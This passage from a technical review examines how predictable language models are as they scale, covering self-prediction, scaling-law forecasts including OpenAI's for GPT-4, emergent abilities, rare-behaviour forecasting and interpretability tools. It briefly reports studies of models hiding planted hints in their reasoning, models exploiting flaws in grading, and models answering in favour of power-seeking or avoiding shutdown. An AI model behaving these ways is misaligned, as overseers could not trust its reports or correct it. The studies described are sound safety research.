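Later researchers have disputed whether the advantage shows special self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better simply because other models differ from it in training data and design. A fair test therefore needs two nearly identical models. In that test, models' stated judgements about grammar and word choice matched their own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, because they can draw on their own learned concepts, but argues that this doesn't show that they observe their own processing.

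The mechanism matters less to a forecaster than whether a predictor that uses less computation does as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tried linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the prompt. In the set-ups it studied, a probe matched the model's own performance. A weighted sum takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic in a forward pass, so some properties of an answer can be predicted with far less computation than the model uses. Fitting the probe still requires examples of the model's behaviour, and the result applies only to the simple properties tested.

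Predictions of more general behaviour have been weaker. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in a certain way across a set of questions. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Information or method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model predicts itself from an abstract description | 0.04 |
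| Model predicts itself from its measured past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Model predicts itself from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| A different model predicts it from its past behaviour | 0.28 |
| Researchers run the model on similar, invented scenarios | 0.14 |

A different model predicted better from the same record of past behaviour, which suggests that the useful information was in the record. Running the model on invented scenarios was the most expensive method and predicted poorly, except for harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, where the correlation was 0.56. A forecaster may have to run a model on the exact questions of interest, because its answers to similar questions can be a poor guide.

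Explanations are more promising. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of one answer helped to predict its other behaviour more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Models can still leave out what influenced them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged self-access "mixed".

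The little evidence on model size suggests that self-prediction improves with capability. In Binder and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 beat other models at predicting itself by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama 70B. But the tests covered few models, which also differ in training, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

### What people expect

People usually judge what a chatbot can do by trying a few questions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined how accurate such judgments remain as models grow. They tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023.

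Even when a language model is good at addition, it can be hard to predict whether it will get a particular sum right. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people began to trust them. But one of these later models might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and then answer correctly when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

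Zhou and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by how often people would expect an average person to fail it. The score depended on the number of carried digits for addition and the number of letters for anagrams. They asked each question in 15 wordings and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant (such as a refusal or an irrelevant reply).

Models made more errors on questions that people consider harder in nearly every case, so human ideas of difficulty help to predict a model's average score. But the models were not reliably right at any level of difficulty. None of the LLaMA models got 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard ones. Larger models with more fine-tuning were right more often and less sensitive to how a question was worded. They also avoided fewer questions, and instead gave plausible wrong answers that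 people checking them often missed.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a person has no idea which questions a model will get wrong, their best guess is always the more likely result. That guess is correct 98% of the time for a model that gets either 2% or 98% of sums right, but only 60% of the time for one that gets 60% right. A model that improves from 2% to 98% therefore passes through a stage where its successes are hard to predict. These older models may have lost some predictability because they were partway through that improvement. An excellent model's remaining errors are rare, but people are also less likely to be looking for them.

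*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other.

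A more capable model can do worse in use because of how people generalise. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn earlier. A user who tries both might give the first model only arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, the first model answers every question it is given correctly and the second gets a third of its questions wrong.

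Vafa and colleagues used their data to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models fitted people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences, but the trend reversed when mistakes had serious ones, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing a few good answers.

Both studies support the view that larger models can be harder for people to predict, but neither shows that prediction takes more computation than running the model. We can easily find out whether GPT-4 gets 3913 + 92 right by asking it, and the user in the calculus example could have avoided the mistake by asking a few test questions.

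### Predicting a model from what it learned

In 2023 some AI safety researchers argued that knowledge of the world is the best guide to a language model's answers. If GPT-4 is given a scene from *Julius Caesar*, altered so that Caesar decides to stay at home on the day of his assassination, knowing about Shakespeare and Roman politics will help far more than knowing about transformers in predicting how the model will continue the play.

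Larger, better-trained models match the probabilities of their training text more closely, so by the same argument they should be easier to predict for anyone who understands that text. An organic chemist, for example, should be good at guessing what a strong model will write about organic chemistry.

Knowledge of this kind sometimes greatly reduces the computation needed for prediction. If a model gets 95% of sums right, a pocket calculator predicts at least 95% of its answers, using a handful of operations where a model of GPT-3's size uses hundreds of billions per token. As models get better at addition, the calculator predicts more of their answers with the same amount of computation. By the saving test, prediction then becomes relatively easier with size. However, the calculator doesn't predict the model's mistakes, and few questions that people ask a large model have answers that can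 be found independently with so little computation.

Knowing the training text well is not enough to predict what a model will write on a given occasion. A Shakespeare scholar predicting a model's continuation of *Julius Caesar* can expect verse and a visit from the conspirators, but can't tell whether Caesar will survive, because many continuations are plausible.

A more serious objection is that developers fine-tune their models after the initial training. Developers train the models on example conversations and reward the answers that human raters prefer, so a chatbot no longer simply continues text as its sources would. Critics of the argument replied that the fine-tuning data would often be more useful to a forecaster than the original text. Companies usually keep those data private.

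A model with low average error can also behave strangely in rare situations. Suppose a model puts 99% of its probability on a meaningless token whenever a text looks unlike anything in its training, and that this happens for one training token in 100,000. Each time, the right token gets a hundredth of its usual probability, which adds 6.6 bits to the loss on that token. The average loss rises by only 0.00007 bits per token, too little for anyone to notice. But if people used the model mainly on unfamiliar texts, it could output nonsense most of the time.

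Knowing how a model works also helps predict some mistakes that no person would make. A model may repeat itself endlessly, or do badly at rhymes and puns because it receives words as tokens, without their spelling. The way developers prepared the text explains even these mistakes better than the network's design does.

### Consistency over repeated attempts

Two models can fail equally often even though one's failures are easier to predict. Suppose each model writes a program many times, and we run the same ten tests on every version. Model A always passes the same nine tests and fails the tenth. Model B passes each test 90% of the time, and its failures are random. After seeing a few of A's results, we can predict the next one exactly, but we can't predict which tests B will fail.

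Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics to measure this difference. If p is the share of attempts that pass a given test, then

error = 1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the squared bias, which measures consistent failure, and the second is the variance, which measures inconsistency. Both are averaged over all the tests, and the variance's share of the total error is called the error-incoherence.

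| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues used this version for SWE-bench, a set of tasks in which models repair real software, and a related one for multiple-choice questions. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question from Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

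The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent. Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same incoherence at a given reasoning length.

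*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one can justify more. The pattern would then come from the questions, regardless of which model answered them.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained transformers of various sizes to imitate a simple program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger transformers ended up closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error.

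*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, consistency held steady or improved with size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 1 to 27 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. It also notes that incoherence, being a ratio, can be high even when the total error is tiny. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, the "Hot Mess" paper's senior author, defended studying how error divides into bias and variance, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to change that division.

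The objection about small errors rules out error-incoherence as a measure of predictability. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error-incoherence on that test is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p. A model that passes 99% of the time therefore scores 99%, and one that passes half the time scores 50%, although the first is far easier to predict. Variance is a better guide, since it is 0.0099 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. If bias and variance both fall as a model grows, but bias falls faster, the model's error-incoherence rises even as its answers become easier to predict.

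Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. For o4-mini on a set of graduate-level science questions, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If a model passes a test 80% of the time, for example, its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.16. Averaging 16 attempts would cut the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.05. The average is much easier to predict than any one attempt, but it takes 16 times the computation. An agent usually can't average over actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

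One run of a model can be a very poor guide to the next. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 comparison of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a single test could have ranked them among the best.

Most of this variance comes from the random choice of tokens, so it is due more to missing information than to limited computing power. Without the random numbers used to choose the tokens, a predictor can at best compute the probability of each answer, however much computing power it has.

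## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Randomness in the choice of tokens largely cancels out in an average over thousands of answers. Developers forecast such averages by training small models first and extrapolating to the large one, because their largest training runs cost too much to repeat.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of training runs of different sizes, usually relating loss to training compute. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

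The formula introduced earlier, which adds a minimum loss to a term for the parameters N and a term for the training tokens D, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted it to runs on a collection of web pages called C4 and obtained

loss = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353.

Each model in the table has ten times the parameters and training tokens of the one above it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so the compute rises a hundredfold with each row.

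| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Loss | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.40 | |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.44 | 1.96 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.18 | 0.39 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.01 | 0.17 |

Someone who has trained only the three smallest models can forecast the largest model's loss without knowing the formula's constants. The loss drops by 1.96 from the first model to the second and by 0.87 from the second to the third, so the second drop is 44% of the first. If each later drop is also 44% of the one before, the next two are 0.39 and 0.17, which gives a loss of 2.01 for the largest model, with 10,000 times the compute of the third.

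Small errors in measured loss become larger errors in the forecast. If the measured loss of the 1-billion-parameter model were 0.02 too high, the same calculation would give 2.06 for the largest model, which is 0.05 too high. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's error in proportion to the logarithm of the distance extrapolated.

Forecasts have varied in accuracy. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula predicted their loss poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the loss of five models to within 1%, at up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

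Careless tuning of the small models may explain some of the failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They got no usable curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. In this respect, the outcome of training becomes easier to predict as models grow. But when Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with fresh sets of runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged farther from it, because each set gave a very different estimate of the minimum loss.

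### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with the curve aC^b + c, where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Those models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at early results from the run, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

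OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming exercises in HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI forecast only group averages, and noted that larger models can do worse on a single exercise.

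Such a forecast saves compute only if the larger model has not yet been trained. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so even one small training run with a ten-thousandth of that compute takes 2.2 × 10²¹. Running the finished GPT-4 on 2,500 prompts of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1,600 times less than the small run, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, if outside estimates of its size are right.

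Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI would train GPT-4. A month before the model's release, the blog post *GPT-4 Predictions* assumed 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. It calculated a loss of 1.87 from those figures, then used a straight line through older models' results to convert the loss into a score of about 79% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The post's sequel, *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, calls the prediction fairly accurate, but a commenter replied that it implied about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave. The original post had also underestimated the training compute by a factor of four.

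The older models' results were already a reason to doubt that straight line. By the post's calculation, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had almost the same loss (2.002 and 1.993), but GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### Sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had already pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that GPT-3's loss fell smoothly with size while its arithmetic improved abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The researchers compared this difference in predictability to weather forecasting, where a single day is much harder to predict than the average for a season.

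Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. From each row of the table to the next, the model grows by the same factor and its loss per token halves.

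| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, the smallest of these models would probably score zero and the next about two, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger ones, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

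Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the sudden abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. Neither rule gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

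A jump like this is predictable if you measure the right quantity. In the table, −ln of the chance that all five tokens are right is 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, so it halves from row to row and is easy to extrapolate. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used the same kind of quantity. However, this quantity is hard to measure on small models. The smallest model in the table gets only about one question in 3,000 right on average, and for longer answers the number of questions needed soon becomes impractical.

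Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the other three get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 50%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect on five families of models and twelve tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, this held for only about 40% of questions, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other tests showed similar patterns.

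These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options can change the score or leave it unchanged, depending on how close either was to being chosen. The 2024 study also found that the Brier score, a graded measure that had smoothed out jumps in the earlier paper, did not make performance predictable again. Forecasting scores on such a test would require a forecast for every wrong option on every question.

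Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test with two graded measures, and both still showed a sudden improvement once the loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another kind of jump, in which training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without, while the average over many runs rises gradually. A curve can then predict the share of runs that succeed, but not whether a particular run will, which is what a developer who can afford only one large run needs to know.

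### How many tasks follow a curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. They found that on 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The figure comes from one set of experiments, and small changes in method can move a task from one category to another. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean curve in a second study, which used a different number of answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models tested covered too narrow a range of loss. Measuring loss on a different text could even reverse which training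 data looked better. Forecasters can rarely tell in advance which tasks will follow a predictable trend.

Apple researchers dispute that test scores are so unpredictable. They argue that forecasting a score directly from training compute works better than forecasting the loss first and converting it into a score, because the errors of the two steps compound. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted test accuracy Q directly from training compute C with the formula

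−ln Q = A/C^α,

after correcting multiple-choice scores for guessing. A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, the average error over twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

This is good evidence that many abilities improve regularly once they begin to appear. But a factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Their method therefore cannot predict an ability that none of the small models has.

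Later work has tried to forecast the irregular tasks as well. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network of about 20 million parameters on the training histories of other language models. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a run, together with the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the accuracies for the rest. Over 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves, even though those curves were given the true future loss. It did better with the individual probabilities than with their average, so the average loss leaves out information that matters for particular tasks. The method needs a fifth of the training run, far more than the thousandth that OpenAI needed.

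Other researchers predict when an ability will appear during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) fixed its forecasting rule in advance and applied it to ten new training runs of a model wider than any it had used before. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten, though with so few runs the true success rate could be as low as 74%. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that uses measurements from training to predict whether a model will later exploit flaws in how its work is graded. Given one model that will do this and one that won't, the method ranks the first as the higher risk 82% of the time.

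All these forecasts depend on the larger model being trained like the smaller ones. Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they are trained on the same data, and they warn that this no longer holds when the data change. Companies also train their models further after the initial run, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this leads to large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

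### What an average leaves open

Predictions of loss and test scores are coarse-grained, and the coarsest are the most reliable. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of every size fell on the same curve when their average score on five tests was plotted against loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that scores on individual tests varied considerably from one point in training to the next, particularly in small models.

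Even a perfect forecast of a model's average score gives little information about which questions it will get right. If a model will get exactly 80 of 100 questions right, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 questions it could get wrong. Knowing which questions are easy narrows the possibilities, but the forecast alone implies only that any given answer has an 80% chance of being right.

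A forecast of loss can miss an entire skill, just as it can miss strange behaviour on rare tokens. If one in 10,000 tokens in the test text is the answer to a sum, learning arithmetic might lower the average loss by only 0.0003, which is too little to notice in a scaling-law fit.

Ganguli and colleagues went further and wrote that larger models "tend to be harder to characterize than smaller ones". They reason that people can give a model any input, so an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to ask for it. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found they could get it to talk about anything. A model with more abilities does need more tests to describe it fully. Each test takes no more passes than it would on a small model, but someone has to come up with the additional tests.

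### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Rare failures barely affect an average, but a model that answers billions of requests will produce some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a few prompts to many on the same model, rather than from a small model to a large one.

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will later receive.
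2. For each prompt, find the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest p, and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find one that risky.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line means −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size. If it keeps shrinking by that factor, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

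When the unwanted behaviour is one particular sentence, p can be computed in a single forward pass, because the model assigns a probability to every token of the sentence. There is no need to sample outputs until the sentence appears. ARC's formulas for random networks also avoid sampling, by working from the weights.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before fine-tuning. Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts about 90,000 prompts based on 900, which take a hundredth as many passes as running all the prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.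 Some forecasts were far off, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

One exact sentence is a poor proxy for harmful help, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, but it needed at least 100 times as many answers. The researchers also tested how different instructions from developers affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no instruction in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one.

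The method uses only the model's output probabilities, so the number of passes it needs does not depend on the number of parameters. Its weak point is the choice of prompts. The tests extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample size, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. The forecasts also assume later prompts come from the same source as the sample, but people trying to misuse a model will change their prompts until something works.

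## How interpretability tools fare as models grow

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. They have fully analysed only small networks, so for language models they settle for partial accounts, such as a description of one neuron or a list of the components behind one skill. If these accounts get worse as models grow, larger models are harder to understand. They would not necessarily be harder to predict, because an account can help a person understand a model without reducing the computation needed to predict its behaviour.

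### Scoring an account as a prediction

To test a description of a neuron, someone who has only the description predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the actual responses. If the actual responses to five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though the prediction for the last token missed the neuron's response.

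A description of a unit can score well even when it is too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, mention a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well because it covers every real response. But if a text contains "stop" 1,000 times and only 20 of those follow "don't" or "can't", 98% of the predicted responses are wrong.

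A stricter test changes the network. Suppose a neuron is said to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 1990 is". A researcher can replace the neuron's value with the one it has for a different year and see whether the answer changes to match. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied both kinds of test to descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the expected effect.

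Researchers can also test an explanation of one part of a model by replacing that part's output with one calculated from the explanation and measuring how much the model's loss rises.

### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the writing and scoring of descriptions of neurons. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron in GPT-2 XL was active and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to estimate the neuron's activity on each token, and a program compared the estimates with the real values.

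OpenAI scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward stages. It reported that just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. According to a summary in Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, scores "plummet" as the explained model gets larger. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of large models may be harder to explain.

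This is the most direct evidence that larger models are harder to interpret, but the scores depend heavily on the tool. They rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and human descriptions were better than GPT-4's. Training the explained model with a different activation function also raised the scores. In layer 10, single neurons scored 0.147 on average, but when the researchers searched for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, the average was 0.718. The decline with size may therefore come from describing each neuron with one short phrase.

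Predicting neuron activity from the descriptions never saved computation. GPT-4 probably takes about 180 times as much arithmetic per token as GPT-2 XL, so using GPT-4 to estimate one neuron's activity takes far more computation than running all of GPT-2 XL. Running GPT-2 XL also gives the exact value of every neuron. Estimating all 307,200 neurons one at a time would take at least 55 million times as much computation as running the model. The falling scores are therefore evidence about how hard larger models are to describe, but they don't show that a way to save computation was lost.

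### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers had developed methods for finding circuits mostly on small models, such as the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time on the MMLU test, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

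Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with a feed-forward stage and an attention stage. Each attention stage has 64 heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, so the model has 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward stages in total. The model adds their outputs together, so one forward pass is enough to measure how much each contributes directly to the score for the right letter. Of these 5,200 components, 45 supplied 80% of the total positive contribution.

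To check that these components mattered, the researchers ran the model on one question but gave the 45 components the values they had on another. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question. Some of the heads attended to the letter beside the right answer and copied it to the output. The researchers could compress the information these heads use to pick a letter into three dimensions without making the heads perform worse.

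The researchers suspected that the three dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads contributed almost nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly. The explanation was accurate for ordinary questions but only partly right for unfamiliar ones.

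The methods carried over to a model about 600 times larger. Finding the direct contributions took one pass for each of 128 prompts, so the compute for this step grew only with the compute needed to run the model. Most of the difficulty was in sorting the components by hand and working out what they represented. Lieberum and colleagues called some of their results contradictory. Their study can't show whether the circuit would be tidier in a smaller model, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task.

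The head with the largest direct contribution is about halfway through the network. A forecaster who knew the circuit could read the answer letter from that head's output and stop there, saving about half the computation of a full pass. The forecast would probably be less accurate than the full model's answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

One explanation for the low scores of single neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate those concepts. It rewrites the list of numbers x that a model holds for a token as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection:

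strengths = TopK(W(x − b))

reconstruction = V × strengths + b.

W and V are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million features on GPT-4, at a point five-sixths of the way through its layers. They fitted a formula to the reconstruction error. With 32 active features per token and n features in total, their constants give

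share of variation missed = 0.20 + 1.49/n^0.163.

| Features | Share of variation missed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% |
| 16 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 22% |

The last two rows are far beyond any size anyone has tested. If the formula holds that far, about a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however many features the autoencoder had. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remainder could be noise or structure that doesn't take the form of a few features. Allowing more active features helps. With 128 instead of 32, the formula gives 23% for 16 million features.

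OpenAI wrote that fully mapping the concepts in the most advanced models might take billions or trillions of features, and that many of the features already found had no clear meaning. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic quoted in a Hyperdimensional essay, suggested that most features could be too rare to find and called them a kind of "dark matter". Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 40 times.

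#### Larger models need more features

Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed more features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly. So larger models are harder for this tool in a sense beyond having more parameters.

The comparison may be unfair to large models because it used 32 active features for every model. If a large model represents more concepts at once while reading a word, 32 features will miss more of them. Increasing the number of active features with model size could give a different result. The computation needed for training also rises faster than the number of features, n. For GPT-4, the training tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65 and the computation per token grows about as n, so doubling the features takes about three times the computation.

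#### The loss after substitution

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with their largest autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting all the activations at that point to zero. Zeroing them raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

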